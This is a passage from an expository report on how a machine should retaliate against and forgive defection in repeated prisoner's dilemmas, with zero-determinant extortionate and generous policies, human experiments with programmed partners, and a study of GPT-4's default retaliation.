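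Let q be the probability that the machine cooperates after the person defects, and suppose for now that future rounds count fully, so that δ is practically 1. A person who always defects then meets cooperation in a share q of rounds and earns qT + (1 − q)P on average. This is no better than R as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P),

which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs.

A person who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R. In the next round the machine retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs them R − S. The expected cost is at least as large as the gain when

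q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 1/3. The machine has to deter both plans, so the smaller number sets the limit. At exactly one third the person earns the same by defecting now and then as by always cooperating, so a cautious designer would forgive a little less often.

In most real relationships δ is below 1 and the limit is lower. A defection brings retaliation only if there is another round and the machine does not forgive, and the probability of both is δ(1 − q). This product replaces δ in tit-for-tat's condition, so it must be at least 2/3. The machine can therefore forgive up to 26% of defections when δ is 0.9, 17% when δ is 0.8, and none when δ is 2/3. If it forgave one defection in three when δ was 0.9, the person would gain an average of 0.2 points from each isolated defection.

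| Policy | Most profitable alternative to cooperating | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Always defect | None |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect every other round, or more often if δ is low | None |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defect in pairs of rounds | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving 20% of defections | Defect, then cooperate | 0.83 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of defections | Defect, then cooperate | 0.74 |
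| Tit-for-tat | Defect, then cooperate | 0.67 |
| Grim trigger | Always defect | 0.50 |

### Policies that tie the two scores together

When any of these policies succeeds in making cooperation pay, both sides earn 3 points a round. A machine can also make cooperation pay while keeping most of the benefit. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of memory-one policies that force a fixed relation between the two players' scores. A score here means the average number of points per round in a very long game. If the machine's score is x and the person's is y, the machine can choose its four probabilities so that

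αx + βy + γ = 0

however the person plays. The machine's designer picks the constants α, β and γ, within limits. Press and Dyson called these policies "zero-determinant", because their proof works by making a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, equal to zero.

Two kinds of policy matter most for cooperation. An extortionate policy takes the payoff for mutual defection, P, as its baseline and makes the machine's gain over P a fixed multiple of the person's. A generous policy takes the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, as its baseline and makes the machine's shortfall from R a fixed multiple of the person's. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) treats the two as members of one family with different baselines.

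#### An extortionate policy

The strongly extortionate program that Hilbe and colleagues tested defects in the first round. After that, it cooperates with probability 0.692 (9/13) if both players cooperated in the previous round, and 0.538 (7/13) if it defected and the person cooperated. If the person defected, it always defects.

A short argument shows how they control the scores. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the same order. Over a long game the machine has to switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It switches to defection with probability 4/13 after mutual cooperation and always after the person exploits it. It switches back with probability 7/13 after exploiting the person. Setting the two rates equal and multiplying by 13 gives

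4a + 13b = 7c.

Relative to the 1 point each gets from mutual defection, the machine gains 2a − b + 4c and the person gains 2a + 4b − c. The machine's gain minus three times the person's is −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero by the equation above, so the machine's gain is always three times the person's. This holds however the person chooses their moves, even with a longer memory or a cleverer plan.

If the person always cooperates, b and d are zero and 4a = 7c. Both sides cooperate in 7/11 of rounds, and the machine defects in the other 4/11. The machine averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points, and the person averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. If the person always defects, the machine does too, and each averages 1 point.

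#### A generous policy

Hilbe and colleagues' strongly generous program opens by cooperating, and its four probabilities are 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11. Balancing its switches in the same way gives 9b = 11c + 4d. The machine earns 3b − 2c + 2d less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, and the person earns 3c − 2b + 2d less. The balance equation makes the machine's shortfall three times the person's.

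A person who always cooperates with this program earns 3 points per round, and so does the program. If the person always defects, the program cooperates in 4/13 of rounds and defects in the rest. The person then averages 5 × 4/13 + 1 × 9/13 = 2.23 points per round, and the program averages 9/13, or 0.69.

| Points per round | Extortionate machine | Person facing it | Generous machine | Person facing it |
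|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Person cooperates in half of rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| Person always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.23 |

Both policies make full cooperation the best reply, because the person can raise their own score only by raising the machine's as well. A person who switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 0.91 points a round against the extortionate machine and 0.77 against the generous one. On these numbers, a designer who cared only about the machine's score would choose extortion, because it gives the person a slightly stronger incentive to cooperate and earns the machine more points in every row.

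The comparison changes if people cooperate less with the extortionate machine. If they always cooperated with the generous machine, it would earn 3. The extortionate machine would earn more than 3 only if people cooperated with it in over two-thirds of rounds, assuming they chose those rounds at random.

#### How far the machine can push

A designer can choose a factor other than three. With the usual payoffs and an extortion factor of χ, the machine can earn at most (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the person at most (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). When χ is 1, as it is for tit-for-tat, each can earn up to 3. When χ is 10, the machine can earn up to 4.13 and the person up to 1.31. As χ grows, the machine's maximum approaches 4.33 and the person's approaches 1, which the person could get by always defecting, so a very high factor leaves them almost no reason to cooperate.

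A machine can control a person's score without giving them an incentive. One with the probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 keeps the person's average score at 2 however they play. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) calls such policies mischief and points out that they have no best reply, since every way of playing earns the person the same. The machine cannot fix its own score this way, so its earnings still depend on how the person plays.

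These results are for games that never end. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) proves that when each round counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ below 1, a player can enforce an extortionate or generous relation only if δ is high enough. For two players, the usual payoffs and a factor of three, repeating the balance calculation with discounting gives a threshold of 9/13, or about 0.69, for both kinds of relation. The designer also has to adjust the four probabilities to δ.

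### What the calculation leaves out

A best reply is only useful to someone who knows which policy they face, and most people have to work that out from the machine's moves. Tit-for-tat is easy to learn because it always copies the person's last move. The extortionate policy is much harder. Suppose both sides have been defecting and the person tries cooperating once. They earn 0 instead of 1, and there is a 46% chance that the machine will defect again in the next round, whereas the generous machine would be certain to cooperate. Someone who gives up after that second defection will conclude that cooperation isn't worthwhile.

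Press and Dyson simulated players who knew nothing about an extortioner's policy and made small changes to their own policies, keeping those that raised their score. All of them ended up cooperating fully, but some needed hundreds of steps or more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) argue that people also need many rounds to learn a policy that uses probabilities, and that the 60 rounds in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment may have been too few.

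Assuming that people know the policy also leaves out the mistaken fear that the machine will defect. Better incentives can discourage people who understand the machine and hope to exploit it, but they cannot reassure someone who wrongly expects it to defect.

People may also care about how the gain is divided. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that self-interested learning could not explain how people played when the most profitable choice was also unfair. Extortion creates this conflict, because the reply that gives the person the highest score also puts them furthest behind the machine. Generous policies avoid it, because the person's highest score comes with an equal split.

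How much a person dislikes being behind can determine whether cooperating feels worthwhile. Suppose that each point by which the machine is ahead feels to the person like losing a fraction k of a point. Under the extortionate policy, every point the person gains puts the machine 2 points further ahead, so cooperating feels worthwhile only if k is below one half. A higher k may be why many people held back from cooperating with Hilbe and colleagues' extortionate programs.

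Refusal can also be a bargaining tactic. Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A person who holds out against the extortionate machine loses 0.91 points a round, but the machine loses 2.73, which puts pressure on whoever runs it. Press and Dyson add that holding out is futile if the extortioner has fixed its policy and left. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) recommends that the victim answer with a generous policy of their own, which weakens the extortioner's threat to carry on. A machine can stick to a policy more reliably than a person can, but its operator can still replace that policy. If customers expect the operator to change a policy that is losing money, holding out may eventually earn them more than giving in.

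## Deciding whether to retaliate and when to forgive

The calculation ranks policies by how well they deter a person who understands them. Psychologists began testing how people actually respond to such policies around 1960. They mostly used programmed partners, meaning that participants thought they were playing another person but the experimenter chose the partner's moves by a fixed rule.

### Early experiments with programmed partners

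Several of these experiments tested whether people would return the cooperation of a partner who never retaliated, and many people took advantage of it instead. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, count *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965) among the experiments in which people exploited an unconditionally cooperative bargainer, either to win or to earn more. Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, later tested eight variables that might restrain a pacifist's opponent.

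In 1960 the psychologist L. Solomon compared three policies: unconditional cooperation, constant defection, and matching whatever the participant did. Matching produced the most cooperation, and participants liked the matching partner best. Keiffer and Deutsch repeated the comparison in 1967 with 192 people in New York, who played for pennies from separate cubicles. In every round participants wrote down what they expected the partner to do. Each person played with several partners in turn, but the earlier partners affected how people treated the later ones, so the researchers analysed only the first 30 rounds. That left six players for each combination of policy and game.

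People cooperated most with tit-for-tat and least with constant defection. They expected the most cooperation from the unconditional cooperator, but in five of the six games it was also the partner they were most likely to defect against when they expected cooperation. Removing the fear of exploitation was therefore not enough to make people cooperate.

The sixth game was an exception. Instead of showing the joint results in a table, the experimenters described what each choice gave the chooser and what it gave the other person. People tended to start by cooperating, and they then cooperated more with the unconditional cooperator than with tit-for-tat. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that unconditional cooperation rewards, and so strengthens, whatever people begin by doing, whether that is cooperating or defecting. With six players per condition, the evidence is weak, but this idea would explain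 why a generous returns policy can work well in a shop with honest customers and badly in one where a few have discovered how to abuse it.

Men and women reacted to different features of a partner's strategy in Hartman's *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, which gave players six options instead of two. Men chose the option that maximised their own gain more often when the partner cooperated unconditionally than when its cooperation depended on theirs. Women's use of that option depended on whether the partner was exploitative, not on whether it responded to their choices.

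Pairs of real players show a similar pattern. Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, compared pairs who settled into cooperation with pairs who settled into conflict. The cooperative pairs followed a policy Santa-Barbara calls cautious trust, in which one player signals cooperation by cooperating more than the other, but also retaliates against defection. In the pairs that ended in conflict, the signals were badly judged, the retaliation was missing, or both. The players chose their own policies, so the comparison cannot prove that retaliation caused the cooperation, but it agrees with the experiments in which the partner's policy was fixed.

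#### How reliably a partner retaliates

Most early studies compared extreme strategies. Pool and Grofman report in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that Stuart Oskamp's 1971 review of experiments with programmed partners contained hardly any evidence on smaller differences in how often a partner copied a player's moves. A few studies had compared a partner that always copied with one that copied half the time, and people cooperated more with the partner that always copied.

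Pool and Grofman varied how reliably a computer reciprocated in games with 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21, most of them at secondary school. Each played three games of 100 rounds against what they knew was a computer. Mutual cooperation paid 5 pfennigs and mutual defection nothing. If only one side cooperated, the defector won 8 and the cooperator lost 3. The computer copied the player's previous move with probability 7/8 in some games and 5/8 in others. Otherwise it did the opposite, so it sometimes forgave a defection and sometimes defected after the player had cooperated.

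With these payoffs, cooperating always costs the player 3 pfennigs in the current round, and the player always gains 8 when the computer cooperates. If the computer copies 7/8 of the player's moves, cooperating makes it 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. That is worth 6 pfennigs on average, so cooperating pays. If it copies only 5/8, the increase is 25 points, worth 2 pfennigs, which doesn't cover the cost. Cooperating pays when the probability of copying is above 11/16.

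| | Computer copies 5/8 of moves | Computer copies 7/8 of moves |
|---|---|---|
| More profitable plan | Always defect | Always cooperate |
| Its advantage per round | 1 pfennig | 3 pfennigs |
| Cooperation in round 1 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| Cooperation in rounds 2–99 | 30.3% | 48.5% |
| Cooperation in round 100 | 8.1% | 19.7% |

Thirty-five of the 41 players cooperated more with the computer that copied them more reliably. When the computer changed between games, cooperation rose from 32% to 48% among players who switched to the more reliable computer and fell from 42% to 26% among those who switched to the less reliable one.

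Players still cooperated in fewer than half of the rounds in which cooperating paid, so they earned about 2.5 pfennigs a round instead of a possible 4. The computer's unprovoked defections may have hidden the pattern from them. A hint that the computer's strategy might depend on their own moves raised cooperation to 55% against the reliable computer. But the hint also raised cooperation from 25% to 37% against the unreliable computer, where cooperating cost the players money.

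### What Axelrod's tournaments established

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning contests between programs. Around 1980 Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. A second tournament drew 62 entries. According to the course notes *direct reciprocity*, many entrants designed programs specifically to counter tit-for-tat, but it won again. Axelrod advised players not to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, not to envy the other player's score and not to be too clever.

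Tit-for-tat cannot beat any single partner. It defects only after the partner has, so it finishes each game either tied or behind by the margin of one round in which only the partner defected. It won the tournaments because they counted total points, and it earned many by cooperating with many partners.

A strategy's rank in Axelrod's tournaments depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod found that tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It came 24th in the second because some of the programs there could exploit its tolerance of single defections. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and argued that tit-for-tat's success also depended on the payoffs, the design of the contest and how success was measured.

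Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran much larger contests. Programs played games of 1,000 rounds, and a program's score determined how many copies of it entered the next generation. The three that did best in a contest of 62 programs were grim trigger, gradual, and a program that switched between tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and constant defection. Gradual answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, and follows each punishment with two cooperative moves. Constant defection on its own did well in some single tournaments but died out over the generations, once the weak programs it exploited had gone.

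A designer should be cautious about applying these rankings to people. Grim trigger does well among programs that either never defect first or would keep defecting anyway, since it loses little by refusing to forgive either kind. People fall into neither group, because they defect once out of curiosity or by accident and give up on partners who seem unfair. They also treat machines differently from other people, whereas tit-for-tat's rivals in the tournaments had no information about what kind of opponent they were playing.

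### A robot whose policy people know

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that they were playing against a robot that used grim trigger, so they did not have to infer its policy. Participants had to answer questions about the robot's rule correctly before they could start, and the screen showed the robot's next move before every choice. The four payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, so cooperating had the higher expected payoff when the continuation probability, δ, was above 45/90, or 0.5. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. The best reply was to cooperate throughout when δ was 0.67 or 0.7, and to defect throughout when it was 0.4 or less.

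People cooperated more when δ was higher, but they often missed the most profitable choice. Among 100 students, 10% opened by cooperating when δ was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. The figures for 149 online workers were 26% and 74%. When δ was 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more. Only two students and one online worker made the most profitable choice in all 48 decisions. The students were still far more sensitive to δ than people who play one another. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that the same change in δ would raise cooperation among inexperienced human pairs only from about 46% to 56%.

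One of the mistakes people made matters for choosing between grim trigger and a milder strategy. After their own defection had triggered permanent retaliation, 52% of the students and 54% of the online workers cooperated at least once, which could only lose them points. Some may have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the robot would keep defecting. The mistake became rarer with practice but didn't disappear. Against tit-for-tat, the same move would have restored cooperation.

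The other mistake was trying to guess the last round. About 78% of the students and 69% of the online workers cooperated for a while in at least one game and then switched to defection, although the chance of another round never changed. If they guessed right, they collected 120 points and escaped punishment. The switch became more common with experience, rising from 10% of students' first twelve games to 14% of their last twelve. Whenever these people guessed wrong, a grim-trigger machine would defect for the rest of the game, even against those who would have gone back to cooperating.

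A machine that retaliates may influence people even when they aren't sure they are playing against it. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which participants knew the probability that their partner was a tit-for-tat robot rather than another participant. They cooperated more when that probability was higher, even though the games had a fixed number of rounds.

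### A machine that learns its own policy

Designers can also let an algorithm find the policy that earns the most. Blonski and colleagues compared such an algorithm with human partners and with a machine that imitated humans. They recruited 1,847 people online, told each which kind of partner they would face, and had them play ten games. In each round, both players earned 90 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 120 and the other earned nothing.

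At the start of each game, the imitator picked one person at random from those who had played against other humans and copied how that person had acted in similar situations. The profit-maximising algorithm had learned by trial and error, playing against the imitator. It based each move on what both sides had done in the previous round and in the first round.

The table gives the share of games in which people opened by cooperating, leaving out each person's first three games.

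| Partner | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Machine imitating humans | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Profit-maximising machine | 10% | 8% | 57% |

Against grim trigger, a player here would earn at least as much by cooperating as by defecting whenever δ was at least 0.375. Blonski and colleagues use a stricter threshold, which allows for the risk that the partner will defect from the start. It is greed plus fear, divided by T − S, which here is (30 + 40)/120, or 0.58. Only the highest of the three values of δ exceeds it. With the report's usual payoffs, the stricter threshold would be 0.6.

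The imitator behaved as people did, so the gap of 11 to 23 points between the first two rows is a machine penalty. The further drop in the third row could be due to the profit-maximising machine's behaviour, its description, or both, since both differed from the imitator's. Experience clearly contributed. In the first game, more than half of participants opened by cooperating, whatever their partner. The profit-maximising machine never opened by cooperating at the two lower values of δ, and people's cooperation with it fell sharply after one game and had almost vanished by the tenth.

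At the highest δ the same machine always opened by cooperating, and people exploited it. They earned 87 points a round on average and the machine earned 56. A gap that large means people defected while the machine cooperated in at least a quarter of rounds. The imitator earned 63 points, so the machine built to maximise profit made less than one that copied ordinary people. This is probably because the profit-maximising machine had trained on the behaviour of people who thought they were playing other people. Simulated customers can mislead a designer in the same way if they are based on data from human sales staff.

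### When a defection is a mistake

A policy that deters deliberate defection also has to handle accidental defection, such as when a driver misjudges a gap or a payment arrives a day late because of a bank holiday. Suppose a person and a machine both play tit-for-tat, and the person defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's move | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D | C |
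| Machine's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Person's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 4 the machine copies the mistaken defection, while the person copies the machine's cooperation from round 3. In round 5 the person defects in response to the machine's defection, while the machine cooperates again. From then on they take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection, and both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

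Only another mistake can break the cycle, and it may make things worse. In each of these rounds, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. An accidental cooperation returns both to cooperating, while an accidental defection leaves both defecting until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare and equally likely on both sides, the players in a very long game spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. If mistakes are rarer, this average takes more rounds to reach but stays the same.

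Generous tit-for-tat can break the cycle by forgiving. If the machine forgives each defection with probability q, it retaliates (1 − q)/q times on average before cooperation resumes. As calculated earlier, when δ is 0.9 the machine can forgive at most 26% of defections without making defection profitable. At that rate it retaliates about three times on average, and at 10% it retaliates nine times. Tit-for-two-tats would never have started the cycle, but anyone who noticed that it lets single defections pass could exploit it.

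When the machine knows that it defected by mistake, it can do better by continuing to cooperate when the person retaliates. The two are then cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. This strategy, which theorists call contrition, gives a person nothing to exploit, because the machine excuses only retaliation that its own error provoked. Gradual's two cooperative moves after each punishment serve a similar purpose. A person who copies the machine's previous move will defect during the first and cooperate during the second, and cooperation continues as long as the machine does not count that defection as a new offence.

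Experiments support some generosity when mistakes are common. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, used a game in which players chose how much to give each other, and random errors sometimes made a gift smaller than the giver had intended. Cooperation fell when the partner returned exactly what it had received, but not when it returned slightly more. The partner gave up little by adding this extra amount, which was enough to stop one disappointing gift from leading to a series of smaller ones.

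People also forgive more when they know that a defection may be an accident. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to resume cooperating after a defection if the researchers had told them that other players sometimes made mistakes. An apology or explanation from a machine might help in the same way, if people believe it.

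Once both sides are defecting, somebody has to cooperate first and risk getting nothing. Tit-for-tat never does this, but generous tit-for-tat sometimes does. Cooper and Kagel studied two-person teams in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and read the teams' discussions. Cooperation increased mainly because teams cooperated first, hoping their opponents would follow. The teams learned to cooperate faster than individual players, and their cooperation was more stable.

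### How language models retaliate by default

In 2025 Akata and colleagues published a study of how language models respond to defection when given no instructions about retaliation. They tested models from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator scored 0.

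One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that, much as grim trigger would. GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the first defection and kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82.

GPT-4 came out ahead only because the program kept cooperating regardless. Against someone who gave up after one failed attempt to restore cooperation and defected from round 3 onward, GPT-4 would have scored 50 points, compared with the 72 it could have had by forgiving. Defecting is also the textbook answer when both sides know which round is the last, so these games favoured harshness. But the known number of rounds does not seem to be why GPT-4 defected, since it did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied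 the chance that the game would continue.

The researchers changed the wording, the order of the options, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. When they told it in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. It started to cooperate again after a defection only when they pointed out that the other player could make mistakes.

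In another experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against GPT-4 without knowing whether their partner was human. For some of them, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the person's move before choosing its own. With this version, both sides cooperated in slightly more rounds, but people's earnings did not change significantly. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its behavior is weak evidence of how current models behave. GPT-5.2, a newer model, has also given long punishments, but Anthropic's shopkeeper agent hardly retaliated. The setting may explain part of the difference. A bare table of points encourages a model to reason like a game theorist, while a shop with chatty customers encourages it to act like a helpful assistant. A designer who has tested a model in one of these settings cannot assume it will respond the same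 way in the other.

### How quickly, how severely and for how long

None of these experiments varied the delay before retaliation on its own, so the case for speed is mainly theoretical. Suppose a machine copies the move a person made k rounds ago. The game then splits into k separate games of tit-for-tat, each with one round in every k, and δ^k takes the place of δ. With the usual payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile for the person if δ^k is at least 2/3. The machine can therefore respond up to three rounds later when δ is 0.9, but has to respond in the next round when δ is 0.8. A delay probably also makes the policy harder to learn. Keiffer and Deutsch attribute tit-for-tat's success to how much people learn from it about the consequences of their choices, and people would learn less if those consequences came several rounds later.

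Retaliation also has to be reliable, and the evidence from people is better on this point. Pool and Grofman's players noticed whether a computer copied seven in eight of their moves or only five in eight, and changed how they played.

The experiments favour restraint in deciding how severely to retaliate. In a study by Deutsch and others, summarised by Keiffer and Deutsch, people could do more than cooperate or defect, and the partner's response to uncooperative moves varied. The most successful partner neither punished nor rewarded these moves. Deutsch concluded that a partner should not return hostility but should make sure that the hostile person gains nothing from it. For example, a shop would refuse the next discount to a customer who had abused the last one, but would not charge them extra. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a machine can protect itself only by defecting, which also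 hurts the person.

Longer retaliation deters defection more strongly, but it also increases the losses from accidental defections. A machine might answer a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the person does, and then return to cooperation. The person does best to defect during the punishment too, and so gives up 2 points in each round of it. The table gives the lowest δ at which the person does better by cooperating, and the machine's expected loss after one accidental defection when δ is 0.9.

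| Rounds of retaliation | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays | Machine's expected loss from one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 0.62 | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 0.54 | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 0.51 | 10.4 points |
| Unlimited (grim trigger) | 0.50 | 21 points |

Retaliating for three rounds deters defection almost as well as grim trigger, with well under half the losses. Tit-for-tat needs only one round when δ is at least 0.67, because the person loses 3 points instead of 2 when restoring cooperation, but they have to understand that they must cooperate first. About half of the participants in Duffy and colleagues' study tried cooperating after a defection even though they knew the robot would never respond, which suggests that many people would understand this.

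## Deciding how much of the gain to claim

The extortionate policies described earlier would earn their operator more than generous ones if people cooperated equally with both. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do.

### When people did not know what they were playing

Hilbe and colleagues tested both kinds of policy in late 2013 on 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one computer program. The students were told that there would be many rounds, but not how many, or whether their partner was a person or a computer. A point in the usual payoff table was worth ten cents.

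Two of the four programs were the strongly extortionate and strongly generous ones analysed earlier, which link the two players' scores by a factor of three. The other two were milder versions with a factor of 1.5. A person who always cooperated with the mildly extortionate program would average 25 cents a round, while the program would average 33.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round if the student always cooperated | Program's actual earnings per round |
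|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 30.0 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 30.0 cents | 23.7 cents |

Programs earned less when they tried to claim more of the gain. The extortionate programs finished ahead of the students they played, but the generous ones earned 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated with the generous programs in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate programs in 34.2%. Students made about €7.65 from the game against the strongly extortionate program and about €16.78 against the strongly generous one.

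The gap widened during the game. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs went from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing against generous programs.

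### Punishment or reciprocity

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the low cooperation as costly punishment, meaning that students gave up money to make an unfair partner lose more. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student whose cooperation rate was 10 percentage points lower lost 0.011 euros a round and cost the program 0.029 euros. Each cent the student gave up took about 2.6 cents from the program, close to the rate in experiments where people can pay to fine one another. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

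The exchange rate does not show why students defected, though, because the program's policy makes its losses about three times the student's in any case. A student who defected out of confusion would have done the same damage. Students also had to realise that cooperation paid before they could knowingly give up money by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues point out that students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives. But the reward for cooperating was easier to see with the generous programs, because they always responded to cooperation with cooperation, while the extortionate ones sometimes defected.

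Ordinary reciprocity could also produce much of the gap. Across the whole experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. If every student had followed those two rates in a long game, cooperation would have averaged about 37% with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, a gap three-quarters as large as the one Hilbe and colleagues found. An extortionate program's unprovoked defections lead a reciprocating student to defect, and once both have defected, the program won't cooperate again until the student does. The calculation may overstate the role of reciprocity, because the averages would hide any students who cooperated or defected throughout.

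McAvoy and colleagues drew their evidence against purely self-interested learning from this experiment, and they favour fairness as the explanation. Students' cooperation with the two strong programs began at about 31%. By the last three rounds it had reached 85.4% with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. Simulated learners whose only goal was to raise their own earnings learned to cooperate with both programs. Those whose goals were equal scores and a high joint total cooperated less with the extortionate one, as the students did. McAvoy and colleagues compared only these two kinds of learner, so their analysis does not rule out simple reciprocity.

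The distinction matters to a designer because a machine can sometimes take a larger share without defecting, for example by charging a slightly higher price. People who react only to defections might accept that, while people who care about equal shares would resist it.

### When people knew it was a computer

The students in Germany may have thought another student was exploiting them, and they may have had too few rounds to learn the programs' policies. Wang and colleagues tested both possibilities in a 2016 experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, using the two strong programs from the earlier study. They told some students that they were playing a fixed computer program and told others only that they had a fixed opponent. Some students played about 60 rounds and others about 500. With the two programs, this made eight groups of 32 students. All the students had pen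 and paper to keep track of moves and scores.

| Rounds | Did students know it was a computer? | Which program earned more | Trend in cooperation with the extortionate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No significant change |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No significant change |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In the other three pairs of groups, students cooperated significantly more with the generous program. Among students who knew they were playing a computer, this difference in cooperation disappeared only in the 500-round games, although McAvoy and colleagues write that it disappears once people know.

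An early version of the same research, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), gives more detail on the two groups that knew about the computer and played 500 rounds.

| | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's points per round | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Student's points per round | 1.70 | 2.75 |
| Students' cooperation, first 100 rounds | 56% | 51% |
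| Students' cooperation, last 100 rounds | 76% | 72% |
| Students' cooperation after the program cooperated | 78% | 66% |
| Students' cooperation after the program defected | 61% | 41% |

Extortion worked in this experiment because students kept cooperating after most of the program's defections. In Germany, students had cooperated only 22% of the time after a partner's defection. The strongly generous program earned about the same in both experiments (2.26 points a round here and 2.37 in Germany), while the strongly extortionate program earned 2.94 here, up from 1.92 in Germany. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, slightly more than the 3 points it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

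The generous program fell well short of those 3 points because students defected in more than a third of rounds. Its forgiveness may have contributed to this, since someone who always defects earns more than twice as much against it as against the extortionate program and so has less reason to look for a better strategy. Cooperation also varied much more between students who faced the generous program, which suggests that some settled for exploiting it.

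Extortion reduced the total gain. The extortionate program and its partner together earned 4.65 points a round, compared with 5.01 for the generous program and its partner, and 6 for two players who always cooperate. The operator of an extortionate machine therefore gains less than the customer loses.

### Learning time, fairness and futility

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why extortion succeeded. Students needed time to discover that cooperating earned them more, and they may have demanded less fairness from a machine than from a person.

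A long game was not enough by itself. Students who did not know they were playing a computer cooperated less and less with the extortionate program over 500 rounds, although they had as much chance to learn as those who knew. Resentment may have kept them from learning what steady cooperation would have earned, because a student who responds to a defection by defecting sees the program defect in the next round. Knowing about the computer was not enough by itself either, since students who knew but played only 60 rounds still cooperated more with the generous program than with the extortionate one.

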